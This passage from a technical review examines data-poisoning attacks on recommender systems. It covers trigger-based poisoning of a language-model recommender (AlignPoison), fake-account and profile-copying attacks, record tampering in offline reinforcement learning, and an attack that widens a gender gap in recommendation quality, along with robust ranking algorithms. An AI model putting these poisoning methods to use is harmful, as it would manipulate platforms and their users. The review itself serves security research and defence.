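$$r_i + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2nT/\delta)}{\eta_i}} + \frac{F}{\eta_i} \le r_j - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2nT/\delta)}{\eta_j}} - \frac{F}{\eta_j}$$

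Here $r_i$ is the product's average click rate, $\eta_i$ is the number of customers who have looked at it, and $\delta$ is a small number that controls the chance of error. The square root accounts for chance, and $F/\eta_i$ accounts for fake feedback, because $F$ fake users cannot shift an average over $\eta_i$ responses by more than that. When FAR cannot yet determine which of several products is best, it puts the one with the fewest responses on top, so an attacker cannot use early fake feedback to keep a product low in the ranking.

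In the two-product example with 764 fake users, FAR is almost certain to have the right order once each product has about 12,200 responses. Its proven limit on lost clicks is about 6,900, compared with about 500,000 for UCB1. But FAR learns more slowly, because it has to collect those responses even if there are no fake users.

The second algorithm, FORC (Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning), does not need $F$ as an input. It adapts a 2018 method by Lykouris and colleagues for bandits with corrupted rewards. FORC runs about $\log_2 T$ copies of the ranking procedure. Each customer goes to copy 2 with probability 1/4, copy 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, and to copy 1 otherwise. Copy 1 learns fast because it gets most of the customers, including most of the fake ones. The high-numbered copies learn slowly but get very few fake users.

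When a high copy establishes that one product beats another, FORC passes this conclusion down to all the lower copies. If this creates a contradiction in a lower copy, such as product 1 and product 6 each beating the other, FORC discards that copy's ranking and every ranking below it. The higher copies also use responses from the lower ones at a reduced weight, which speeds up their learning without exposing them to many fake responses.

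Golrezaei and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of products, the clicks lost by FAR grow at most as $F + \log T$. For FORC the limit grows as $F\log T$ when there are fake users. Both results hold whatever the fake users do. But the constants are so large that FORC's bound guarantees nothing in the two-product example, where it is about 78 million lost clicks among a million customers. FAR's bound also guarantees nothing in larger problems. With ten products and 20,000 fake users among two million customers, it exceeds seven million lost clicks.

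Their evidence for that larger case comes from a simulation rather than the proofs. Real customers looked at only the top four of the ten products. The fake users tried to promote the sixth- and seventh-best, and three quarters of customers were fake until all 20,000 fake users had arrived. In 100 runs, a version of UCB for rankings quickly settled on a list with the promoted products in the top four and kept losing clicks until the end. FAR and FORC did worse than UCB at first but eventually found the best ranking. FORC lost fewer clicks than FAR, although FAR knew the number of fake users and FORC did not. FAR allowed for only half the number of fake users that the proof requires, and the team found that a smaller allowance made it more likely to settle on a bad ranking.

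They also report that all three algorithms would do better if the fake users arrived later or always clicked, so the simulation represents a well-planned attack. The shop in the model is much simpler than a modern recommender. Each product has one click rate for all customers, and the shop keeps no personal histories. It also compares every pair of products separately, which would be impractical for a catalogue of millions.

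## Experiments that poison reinforcement learning and adversarially trained recommenders

Proofs about bandits and linear models cannot show how a neural recommender reacts to injected data, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Few experiments poison a model trained by reinforcement learning. PARL and AlignPoison do, both with recommendation data. Two other studies poison closely related methods, but their data come from simulated medical treatment, robot control and driving.

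### PARL

*PARL* injects false interaction records into the training data of recommenders based on deep reinforcement learning, whereas *Adversarial Attack and Detection on Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation System* (2020) perturbs only the input of a trained model.

A PARL attacker has to decide which items each fake account interacts with. The attacker can't change an item slightly, a difficulty that IRGAN's generator also faced, and an account with 20 interactions in a catalogue of 1,000 films has $10^{60}$ possible histories. PARL searches for good ones in three phases, and its core idea is to raise the target's rank while keeping the other items in the same order. If a user's list was A, B, C, E and the target is D, the attack aims for D, A, B, C, E. The rest of the list is as useful as before, so a platform that tracked only its overall click rate would probably notice little.

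PARL also rearranges each fake account's items so that the sequence resembles a real user's. Order matters in reinforcement learning because the history is the state, but it makes no difference to a recommender that only counts which items occur together, like the rule in the first film example. In the Q-learning example, the false reward for D affected real viewers because the fake accounts had first finished A and then C, as real viewers did. If the accounts had watched films in an unrealistic order, they would have attached the reward to a state that real viewers seldom reach, and it would have had much less effect on what those viewers saw. A realistic order also makes the accounts harder to detect.

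The abstract reports that the attack works on three real-world datasets and conceals its accounts better, without giving a figure for either. This supports the claim that injected records can steer such recommenders, but doesn't show how many accounts an attacker would need. The abstract describes the injected data as records of interactions between user and system. If the attacker in the experiments also writes the system's recommendations in those records, the results may overstate what fake accounts could do.

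### AlignPoison

Zhang and colleagues published AlignPoison, an attack on generative recommenders, in October 2026. Their victim is a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained in two stages, as Kuaishou did with OneRec. The first stage taught it to predict the next item in a user's history. The second was reinforcement learning with a policy-gradient method, which sampled 16 recommendations for each history. The description of the second stage does not specify the reward.

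The data were two sets of Amazon reviews, for industrial supplies and office products, and MicroLens, a set of short-video histories. Each set has fewer than 40,000 training interactions, compared with Kuaishou's 18 billion samples a day.

The attack links an obscure target to a popular trigger. Zhang and colleagues took the 20 most popular items as triggers and paired each with a target from the least popular fifth of the catalogue. Every false history has one or two ordinary items, then the trigger, then the target.

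AlignPoison's contribution is its choice of the ordinary items, the prefix $Q$. The attacker sends candidate prefixes to the recommender before the attack and notes how high the trigger ranks in the lists that come back. A high rank suggests that real users often go from this prefix to the trigger. The attacker also counts how often each item appears in all the returned lists, as a stand-in for its popularity. Multiplying the two signals gives a score $U(Q)$, and the attacker draws prefixes for the false histories with probability

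$$P(Q) = \frac{e^{U(Q)/\alpha}}{\sum_{Q'} e^{U(Q')/\alpha}}$$

With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, a prefix that scores 0.5 higher than another gets about 2.7 times as many false histories. A smaller $\alpha$ concentrates the budget on a few prefixes, and a larger one spreads it out. Smaller and larger values both did worse on the office products.

The table gives the percentage-point increase in how often the target reached the top ten for test histories that end with the trigger.

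| Dataset | False histories as a share of training data | Random items, no trigger | Random items, then trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial supplies | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial supplies | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

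The trigger accounts for most of the effect. False histories that end in the target without a trigger before it achieve almost nothing, and adding the trigger to the same random items is enough for a large effect. The chosen prefixes help further on five of the six rows, but on office products at 1% they add only 0.4 points. In an ablation on office products, random prefixes raised the target into the top three for an extra 10.0% of test histories. Choosing prefixes by popularity alone gave 4.8%, choosing them by the trigger's rank alone gave 11.2%, and combining the two gave 16.6%. Only the combination was clearly better than random prefixes.

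#### Why so few histories are enough

If each training interaction counts as one history, a 0.5% budget on MicroLens is about 190 false histories, or nine or ten for each of 20 targets. Each target had one to five genuine interactions, so the false records outnumber the real ones by at least about two to one.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the triggers occur 300 to 500 times each in the clean MicroLens data, far more often than in the false histories, and conclude that the attack does not work by sheer numbers. But the next recommendation depends on how often each item follows the trigger, and real users go on from a popular video to hundreds of different ones. If a trigger appears 400 times in real histories and the videos that follow it are scattered, ten false histories make the target about 2.4% of the videos that follow, which could easily put it among the ten most common. Without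 the trigger, the same ten histories link the target to ten unrelated videos, once each.

On industrial supplies, the clean model placed the user's real next purchase in its top ten for only 8% of ordinary test histories, whereas the attack at 0.5% put the target there for an extra 36.7% of histories ending in the trigger. A repeated false pattern is easier to learn than the choices of real shoppers. In one test case, a customer had bought cutting oil, an angle gauge and the trigger, a digital caliper. The clean model did not list the target, a metal clamp, among its 50 candidates, but the poisoned model ranked it first.

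On MicroLens, a trigger accounts for roughly 1% of interactions, so a gain of 23 points after the trigger would average about 0.2 points over all recommendation requests. That is the same order of magnitude as the 0.38% that Mao and colleagues reached with their smallest budget, though the datasets and list lengths differ.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Doubling the budget did not improve the attack on MicroLens, and it made the version with random prefixes slightly worse. On the two Amazon datasets, the poisoned models' ordinary accuracy was higher at a 0.5% budget than with no attack. On MicroLens, the hit ratio at ten fell from 6% to 4%, then rose to 5% with twice as many false histories. Poison should not make a recommender more accurate, so differences of a couple of points are probably noise. The main results have no error ranges, but the gap between using and not using a trigger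 is too large and consistent to be noise.

The attacker also needs an interface that accepts any history and returns recommendations, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. The number of queries is less of an obstacle. On MicroLens, the gain was 18.4 points with 20 queries and 22.5 with 100, compared with 23.2 for the full search.

Unlike YouTube's policy, the victim learns from everything a user bought or watched, so the attacker can write these histories without waiting for recommendations. In this respect, the experiment tests the imitation stage of a generative recommender more than learning from rewards.

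### Misjudging a new policy from an old log

Off-policy evaluation uses a platform's log to estimate what a new policy would earn before the platform gives it to real users. The example of the twenty false clicks used its simplest form. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) asked how far an attacker could shift such an estimate. An attacker could get a bad policy approved by raising the estimate, or a good one rejected by lowering it.

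The experiments used five simulated problems and no recommendation data. Two were medical, with a policy that chose chemotherapy or HIV drugs. The others were a small grid world and two standard control tasks, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. The attacker knows the log, the new policy and the evaluation method, and changes only the recorded states, each by a limited amount. The attacker computes an influence score for each record, which measures how fast the final estimate changes as that record changes, and then alters the records with the highest scores. Random changes of the same size had no significant effect, so the attack depends heavily on this inside knowledge.

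The most instructive result concerns two ways of using propensity weights. For session $i$, let $\rho_{it}$ be the product of the ratios $\pi/\beta$ over its first $t$ steps, and $r_{it}$ the reward at step $t$. One method, called PDIS, divides by the number of sessions $N$:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho_{it}\,r_{it}$$

The other, CPDIS, divides by the sum of the weights at each step:

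$$\hat V = \sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{\sum_i \rho_{it}\,r_{it}}{\sum_i \rho_{it}}$$

Both need the old policy's propensities, which a separate model estimates from the log. Altered states distort its estimates. If it estimates that the old policy rarely took the logged actions, the weights become huge. Lobo and colleagues kept every estimated propensity at or above 0.01, which limits a single ratio to 100, but five such ratios can still multiply to ten billion.

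The table gives 95% intervals for the error in the estimate, as a percentage of its original value. BRM estimates long-term values directly, as Q-learning does, and WDR combines such an estimate with propensity weights.

| Problem | BRM | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Grid world | 95–98 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
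| Pole on a cart | 0 | 4–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Car on a hill | under 0.1 | 98–100 | 47–99 | under 0.1 |

The size of the attack behind these figures is unclear. The paper's introduction attributes an error of more than 340% in the HIV problem to changes in 3–5% of the states, but the table containing that figure lists the corrupted share as 1.0, which by the paper's definition would be every record.

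CPDIS and WIS, which both divide by the sum of the weights, held up in four of the five problems but failed on the car problem. Lobo and colleagues suggest that this division limits the influence of any single record.

It would help less against injected clicks. In the example of the twenty false clicks, dividing by the sum of the weights would lower the uncapped estimate for item B from 9.8 to 0.91, the same figure that re-estimating the propensities gave. Lobo and colleagues altered states but not rewards, so their robustness results do not cover false rewards.

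The other results also need care when applied to a platform. An outsider with fake accounts does not know which policy the platform is about to evaluate and cannot edit the histories of real users. The test problems had two to four actions, while a recommender has thousands or millions. The policies that produced the logs were also almost identical to the ones under evaluation, since they took a random action only 5% or 10% of the time. A new recommender may differ far more from the old one, which would make its weights larger and less stable even without poisoned data. A live test would expose a false estimate, but a platform that uses off-policy evaluation to choose which policies to test live might never test a good policy that scored badly.

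### Altered records in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, without further interaction. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on it in three simulated robot tasks and a driving simulator. The attacker supplies or processes part of a shared dataset and alters existing records to make the resulting policy perform badly, without aiming for any particular behaviour.

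The attack rests on an idea that also lies behind propensity weights. Let $d(s,a)$ be how often a policy meets a state and action, and $\mu(s,a)$ how often the dataset contains them. The largest ratio between the two,

$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

measures how badly the data cover the policy's behaviour, and a larger $C$ loosens the guarantee on the learned values. Over a sequence of $l$ steps the ratio can grow to $C^l$. If the policy does something twice as often as the data at every one of five steps, the sequence as a whole can be 32 times as frequent under the policy. This is an upper limit, and real errors may be much smaller.

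Zhou and colleagues therefore look for rare sequences and remove them:

1. Group similar pairs of state and action into a small number of clusters, eight in the main tests on a walking robot.
2. Describe each five-step sequence by its clusters and merge repeats, so that "straight, straight, straight, left, left" becomes "straight, left".
3. Find the rarest of these patterns.
4. Change the recorded states and actions by at most 5% of their size, so that each rare pattern turns into a common one.

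Altering 1% of the data in this way cut the average reward by 83%. The cut was 90% when the attacker grouped the data using the internal features of an agent already trained on it. An attacker with access to only 1% of the dataset still reduced the walking robot's reward by 70%. The attack on that robot cut the reward by 86% with repeats merged and by 69% without merging.

These small changes have large effects, but the attack does not carry over directly to a recommender. An attacker can shift a robot's recorded joint angle by 5%, but can't make the same kind of small change to a record of which film someone watched. Fake accounts also can't alter genuine rare sequences, and can only slightly reduce their share of the log. The closest match would be a recommender trained on data that an outside supplier had tampered with.

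A mistake is also more serious for a robot than for a recommender, because one wrong movement can make the robot fall and end the run, whereas a user usually scrolls past a poor recommendation.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds to the exposure

Ordinary recommenders can be poisoned too, so a successful attack on a reinforcement learning recommender does not show that its training method made it more vulnerable. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) attacked a standard neural network that predicts which items each user will like, without reinforcement learning or a discriminator. With 5% fake users on MovieLens 1M, randomly chosen target films reached a hit ratio of 0.99%, about 1.2 times the best result of earlier attacks. This means roughly 300 fake accounts got a film recommended to about 60 people. When the attacker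 knew only 30% of the ratings, the hit ratio was 0.92%.

Their most striking result, that unpopular items on Last.fm reached 52.6 times as many users, reflects how rarely the service recommended those items before as much as it reflects the strength of the attack. Comparing these results with Zhang and colleagues' does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the datasets, budgets, test users and targets all differ.

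A fair comparison would train both kinds of recommender on the same poisoned log. Zhang and colleagues changed the network but kept the training method. When they replaced one language model with another, Llama, the gain on MicroLens fell from 23.2 to 18.7 points. They did not report the attack's effect on the model after its first, supervised stage, although testing it would have needed no extra training because the second stage starts from that model.

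The result is hard to predict. If the reward favours the item that came next in the log, as JD's rule does, the second stage would reward the victim for repeating the false pattern. A reward from a separate model trained on clean feedback could instead weaken that pattern.

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Zhou and colleagues' robots and driving simulator. Alongside three offline reinforcement learning methods (CQL, BEAR and BCQ), they attacked behaviour cloning, which simply learns to copy the logged actions and ignores rewards. Averaging the loss of reward over the four tasks gives:

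| Learner | Uses rewards | Loss of reward, attacker uses raw data | Loss of reward, attacker uses learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | yes | 82% | 89% |
| BEAR | yes | 85% | 91% |
| BCQ | yes | 81% | 88% |
| Behaviour cloning | no | 82% | 89% |

Behaviour cloning lost as much as the others, which suggests that the damage came from the missing sequences and not from the use of rewards. However, on the walking robot, a version of CQL that added up rewards over five steps lost 91%, compared with 86% for the one-step version. This fits the Q-learning example and suggests that the use of rewards may add to the damage, but a small difference on one task is weak evidence for a general claim.

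The comparison also leaves out attacks that use false rewards, which matter most to a seller. A fake account supplies false rewards to a policy that learns from clicks, but these cannot affect behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards. The attack by Zhou and colleagues changes states and actions, which both kinds of learner use.

Even with the same log, a comparison could mislead if the attack had been designed for one of the victims. AlignPoison chooses its prefixes by querying the model it will poison, so the same histories might do less to another recommender even if an attacker could steer that one just as easily. Researchers would need to fit an attack to each victim and also try each attack on the others. Some attacks do transfer. Huang and colleagues designed fake profiles without knowing the victim network's structure, and on a smaller MovieLens dataset the target films still reached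 about 5.5 times as many users. Trigger items also work outside generative recommenders. Mao and colleagues used one to connect users to the target in a common type of recommender, with fewer fake profiles than direct promotion needed.

### Adversarially trained victims

Experiments that poison a recommender trained against a discriminator are hard to find. Huang and colleagues name adversarial networks and deep reinforcement learning among the methods that recommenders use, but attack neither. The model that AlignPoison attacks has no discriminator, and the studies by Lobo and by Zhou do not involve recommenders. Predictions about how false records would pass through IRGAN, CFGAN or a simulator therefore still come only from the equations.

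Testing adversarially trained recommenders would not take long, since CFGAN trained in well under an hour in the 2022 reproduction. A researcher could add the same fake profiles to the log, train CFGAN and the simpler methods, and measure the target film's hit ratio among real users. The results would show whether CFGAN's penalty on untouched items limits the film's promotion. IRGAN would allow a cleaner test, because Deshpande and Khapra have already built a version without the generator, and a difference in hit ratio between the two versions would come from the adversarial part.

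Measuring how poisoning affects a policy trained on a learned simulator requires a more careful set-up. The researcher would fit one simulator to the clean log and another to the poisoned log, train a policy on each, and compare the two policies on users whose data neither simulator was fitted to. The held-out users on whom Chen and colleagues tested their simulator-trained policies would be suitable, provided none of them were fake.

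## Experiments that train an attacker with reinforcement learning or adversarial networks

The last section covered victims trained with reinforcement learning. Some researchers instead use it to train the attacker, as a policy that learns which items a fake account should interact with. Others use adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce whole fake profiles. The victims in these experiments are mostly ordinary recommenders that learn without rewards or a discriminator, so a successful attack on them does not show that reinforcement learning recommenders are easy to manipulate. Despite its name, DRLAttack targets recommenders that do not use deep reinforcement learning, whereas the victims in *PARL* do.

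### Choosing a fake account's history step by step

An attacker builds a fake account's history one item at a time, and the effect depends on the whole combination. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the target item plus the items the account has used so far, the action is the next item, and the reward is the target's exposure, often measured as its hit ratio among users whose lists the attacker can observe or simulate. The reward usually comes only after the history is complete and the recommender has processed it, so the learner has to work out which earlier choices contributed to the reward.

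The invented film service from the first section shows why the choices depend on each other. Suppose its rule looks at everyone who has finished at least one film that the user also finished, and recommends the unseen film that most of them finished. Two fake accounts with identical histories try to promote film D:

| Films each fake account finishes | Ana gets | Ben gets | Chloe gets | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
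| A, D | D | D | A | 2/3 |
| C, D | C | D | D | 2/3 |
| A, C, D | C | D | A | 1/3 |

Finishing both A and C halves the reward, because the accounts then also supply evidence that A and C belong together. An attacker who didn't know the rule could discover this by trying the three histories and comparing the rewards.

An attacker can run few trials against a real recommender. The attacker must choose among thousands of items at each step, and may have to wait for the service to retrain before seeing a result. If the service retrained once a day, 1,000 trials would take almost three years. The published attacks differ mainly in how they handle the large number of choices and the slow feedback.

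### Learning on a substitute recommender

According to *Adversarial Attacks for Black-box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), PoisonRec (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) was the first method to use reinforcement learning to generate fake profiles against a recommender whose workings the attacker cannot see. Its reward is based on the number of page views the target item receives.

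*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced LOKI the same year. LOKI is designed for an attacker who gets little feedback from the platform and does not know when the platform retrains. LOKI therefore learns on a local substitute that combines the rankings of several recommenders, which the attacker has trained on the platform's user histories.

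Retraining even the substitute after every trial would be slow, so LOKI estimates what a false record would do. It uses an influence function, a tool from statistics that approximates how a model would change if one training record counted slightly more. If $f$ is the score that the model gives the target for some user, a false record $z$ changes it by about

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

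Here $N$ is the number of training records, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $L(z)$ the loss on the false record. The estimate is large when training on the record would push the parameters in the direction that raises the target's score. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how strongly the other records constrain the parameters. The formula is accurate for small changes to the data, but a full attack may add enough records to make it less accurate.

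To reduce the number of choices, LOKI's policy picks a group of items, and the attack then draws an item from that group at random. One group contains the target items, another contains items that the targeted users have already chosen, and the rest are clusters of similar items.

Zhang and colleagues tested LOKI on Amazon beauty products, with 22,363 users and 12,101 items. The fake accounts made up 3% of users and performed 15 actions each, to promote 20 items to 20 chosen users. The victim models were BPR, a ranking method that ignores the order of a user's actions, and FPMC, which also learns which item tends to follow which. LOKI's targets appeared in the chosen users' top tens over eight times as often, on average, as those of the best simple attack, which mixed the targets with random or popular items, but the absolute rates stayed low. Against FPMC the rate was 5.5%, or about one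 of the 20 chosen users per target. The abstract lists two datasets and four victim models, but the results cover one dataset and two models.

FPMC was easier to steer than BPR. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because a model that can learn more complicated patterns from real users can also learn more complicated false ones. If that holds generally, better recommenders are more exposed, but a comparison of two models on one dataset is weak evidence for it.

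### Copying real people's histories

Fan and colleagues proposed CopyAttack because generated profiles can look unlike real ones. Their attacker copies the histories of real users from another service that offers many of the same items, for example from Flixster to MovieLens. One policy selects the users to copy, and a second sets how much of each history to keep, as a window around the target item that covers 10% to 100% of the history.

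Choosing among 93,702 Flixster users at every step would be slow, so the attack arranges them in a tree that groups similar users. With three levels and about 46 branches at each, the policy evaluates roughly 140 options instead of 93,702. The attack also skips users whose history doesn't include the target item.

The reward comes from 50 accounts that the attacker has already planted on the victim service. After every three copied profiles, the attacker checks how many of these accounts are now recommended the target item. An extended version, CopyAttack+, adds a second reward from a substitute recommender trained on the source service's data.

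The attacker could copy at most 30 profiles, and the 50 targets each had fewer than ten genuine interactions. The table gives HR@20 in percent. The column for random copies shows the best of three versions, which keep 40%, 70% or all of each history.

| Victim's data (source of copies) | No attack | Generated profiles, as in PoisonRec | Random copies that include the target | CopyAttack | CopyAttack+ |
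|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 10M (Flixster) | 3.8 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 26.0 | 29.2 |
| MovieLens 20M (Netflix) | 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 | 27.0 | 28.4 |
| Book-Crossing (Amazon) | 17.8 | 19.0 | 23.7 | 29.3 | 32.9 |

Copying the profiles of random users who liked the target item achieved between a quarter and two thirds of CopyAttack's gain without any learning. The policy accounts for the rest, which is substantial on MovieLens 20M.

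The hit ratios in this table look too high. Before any attack, obscure books appeared in 17.8% of top-20 lists, although the average book in a catalogue of 5,446 appears in only 0.4% of them. The test may have ranked each target against a short sample of other items, which is a common shortcut. If so, the hit ratios would be much lower over the whole catalogue.

The main victim model was also never retrained. It was a graph neural network, which computes an item's representation from the users connected to it, so new accounts changed its output at once. Under NIST's distinction, this is closer to test-time perturbation than to data poisoning. Fan and colleagues repeated the test on MovieLens 10M with NeuMF, a neural recommender that has to be retrained, and CopyAttack again beat the alternatives. But they call attacks on models that retrain "infeasible in practice" against somebody else's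 service, because the attacker would need to know when it retrains, and they recommend them to platforms that want to test their own systems.

### Feedback from planted accounts

*DRLAttack*, by a different team (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), returned to generated user profiles. Its attacker is a deep Q-network that picks items from a shortlist, some similar to the target item and some ordinary. In the full-knowledge version, the attacker retrains the victim recommender on the poisoned data and counts the real users whose top ten recommendations include the target.

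With 3% fake accounts and 30 interactions each, the attack on BPR reached an HR@10 of 1.1% on MovieLens 100K, 0.9% on MovieLens 1M and 1.7% on Last.fm. The best of three simple attacks, which picked at random from a similar mixture of items, reached 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.6%. On MovieLens 100K, the attack promoted one film with about 28 accounts and was tested on 637 users, so 1.1% is seven people and 0.5% is three. Of the 943 users in the dataset, 206 had rated the film, so it was not obscure. The results don't include a figure for the unpoisoned recommender, so some of the seven might have been recommended the film anyway.

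Fake histories of 50 interactions per account gave slightly lower hit ratios than histories of 30 on all three datasets, which fits the film example.

In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the recommendation lists shown to 30 planted accounts. The reward also depends on the target's position in the list, and a recurrent network keeps track of the choices so far. With 3% fake accounts, HR@10 on MovieLens 100K was 19%, against 6% for the best simple attack. An attacker who knows less cannot plausibly do 17 times better than one who knows more, and the test users had changed. The black-box figures come from 100 users with fabricated records, half modelled on active users and half on inactive ones. The simple attacks also scored far higher on these users than before. The ranking of the attacks is still informative, but the 19% does not estimate how many real people would be shown the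 film.

### Overwriting real users' histories

Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potent but Stealthy* that attacks with many fake profiles are impractical. Their attack, CREAT, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, uses no fake accounts and instead replaces one or two items in real users' histories with the target item. A policy chooses the position to overwrite and is trained with GRPO, the method Kuaishou uses to train its recommender.

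The reward is not exposure. One part of it measures how far the target lies from what surrounds it in the history:

$$R_{\text{dir}} = \sum_j \big[\, d(h(\text{before}_j), h(v^*)) + d(h(v^*), h(\text{after}_j)) \,\big]$$

The sum runs over the overwritten positions $j$, $v^*$ is the target item, $h$ is the recommender's internal vector for an item or a stretch of history, and $d$ is the distance between two vectors. The reward is higher for a thriller placed among a user's romantic comedies than for one placed among other thrillers, because the first placement teaches the recommender to offer the thriller to people with different tastes. Another reward increases with the variety of the stretches of history around the target, and a penalty grows if the altered history differs too much from the original.

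The team tested the attacks on a recurrent network (NARM) and a transformer (BERT4Rec). Each attack had full knowledge of the victim model and could alter 10% of all histories. The table gives HR@10 in percent. The "Popular items" attack surrounds the target with popular items. SSL Attack is an earlier method based on adversarial networks that the team adapted to the same setting.

| Dataset | Victim | No attack | Popular items | SSL Attack | CREAT |
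|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | NARM | 1.7 | 7.0 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| MovieLens 1M | BERT4Rec | 1.3 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| Amazon beauty | NARM | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Amazon beauty | BERT4Rec | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 26.0 |
| MovieLens 20M | NARM | 2.2 | 22.1 | 17.4 | 30.4 |
| MovieLens 20M | BERT4Rec | 0.5 | 24.3 | 11.4 | 26.3 |

CREAT leads in every comparison, but not always by the 20% that Su and colleagues state. In the last row, it beats the popular-items attack by 8%, and by only 3% on the share of users who get the target in first place. Its advantage is clearer for targets in the least popular group. On MovieLens 1M with BERT4Rec, it put such items in 7.1% of lists, while the two other attacks compared stayed at zero.

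Dropping the penalty strengthened the attack in every case tested, so concealment weakens the attack. It is hard to tell by how much, because CREAT's hit ratios against NARM in that comparison don't match the main results. They are 1.6% on MovieLens 1M and 56.3% on the beauty data, compared with 14.3% and 15.0% in the main results.

CREAT's weak point as a model of a real attack is the access it requires. On MovieLens 20M, an attacker would have to alter the records of almost 14,000 real people, one user in ten. Buying fake accounts looks easier than gaining that much write access.

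### Widening the gap between men and women

In *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (June 2026), Wang and Ge trained an attacker to make a recommender serve one group of users worse than another, rather than promote an item. A competitor might do this to damage a platform's reputation. The reward is the absolute difference in recommendation quality between men and women. One policy picks the items in each fake profile. Another picks the account's stated gender, because a recommender that tries to treat men and women equally uses that information in training.

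The attacker does not know the victim model, so it learns on a substitute that uses matrix factorisation, an older method that scores an item by multiplying a user vector and an item vector. The victims were NCF, a neural recommender, and LightGCN, a graph network, each trained with and without a term that penalises unequal treatment. The attack used 180 fake accounts on MovieLens 1M and 60 on a Last.fm dataset with 587 users. The table shows four of the eight cases, with accuracy as NDCG@50 multiplied by 100.

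| Victim and data | Men, before → after | Women, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, Last.fm | 26.0 → 23.3 | 23.9 → 19.3 | 2.15 → 4.02 |
| LightGCN with fairness term, Last.fm | 23.7 → 21.1 | 23.9 → 17.7 | 0.13 → 3.41 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens | 6.06 → 5.90 | 5.87 → 5.63 | 0.19 → 0.27 |
| NCF with fairness term, MovieLens | 4.42 → 4.68 | 4.47 → 4.76 | 0.05 → 0.08 |

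The attack did real harm in the Last.fm rows, where both groups lost accuracy and women lost more. The fairness term did little to prevent this. On MovieLens the changes are tiny. In the last row, both groups gained accuracy and the gap widened in women's favour, which counts as a success for the attacker because the measure is the absolute difference.

Wang and Ge report that the attack increased the NDCG gap of the recommenders with a fairness term by 1,260% on average. The average is this high mostly because the two Last.fm cases started from very small gaps, 0.05 and 0.13, and rose by at least 2,400% each. The two MovieLens cases rose by about 60%. The Last.fm averages for women also come from only 220 people, and Wang and Ge give no error ranges.

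Wang and Ge compared their attack with two existing attacks that they adapted to the same goal. Their own attack did better on most measures, but one of the adapted attacks raised the NDCG gap for plain NCF on Last.fm to 3.04, while theirs raised it to 2.21.

### Fake profiles that resemble real ones

An adversarial attacker uses the same pair of networks as IRGAN or CFGAN, but the generator's output goes into the victim's log and not to users. The discriminator compares generated profiles with real ones from the attacker's copy of the data. Its verdict is one part of the generator's training loss, and the attack's effect is the other:

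$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(\hat x))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{attack}}$$

$D(\hat x)$ is the discriminator's estimate that the generated profile $\hat x$ is real, $L_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the target gains exposure, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Suppose 30% of the real people who finished film A also finished C, but only 5% of the generated profiles with A contain C. By the formula for an optimal discriminator in the section on adversarial training, a generated profile with both films scores 0.30/0.35 = 0.86, and one with A but not C scores 0.70/1.65 = 0.42. The generator therefore adds C to more profiles. When 30% of the generated profiles with A contain C, both kinds score 0.5, and adding C no longer raises a profile's score.

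The target item disturbs this balance. If one real user in 1,000 has finished the target film, D, and every fake profile includes it, an optimal discriminator scores every fake profile at about 0.001, whatever else it contains. This would push the generator to leave out D, but a generator that matched real users perfectly would not promote the film. The attack term therefore has to outweigh that pressure, or the attacker has to hide the target from the discriminator.

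Early designs differed in how they combined the attacker's goal with the need for realistic profiles. Christakopoulou and Banerjee's *Adversarial Attacks on an Oblivious Recommender* (2019) first trained a generator to imitate real users, then adjusted its profiles by gradient steps towards the attacker's goal. AUSH, by Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), trained for both aims together and added a loss for failing to reconstruct real profiles. Its successor Leg-UP (2022) builds each fake profile from a real user's and produces whole-number ratings, as a real user would. It measures the attack's effect on a substitute recommender, while a discriminator keeps the profiles plausible.

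The SSL Attack results in the CREAT table are the closest comparison here between adversarial networks and reinforcement learning. SSL Attack beat the popular-items attack in three of the six cases and lost to CREAT in all six. This is a weak test of the general approach, because SSL Attack was designed to inject fake profiles, and Su and colleagues used it to alter real ones.

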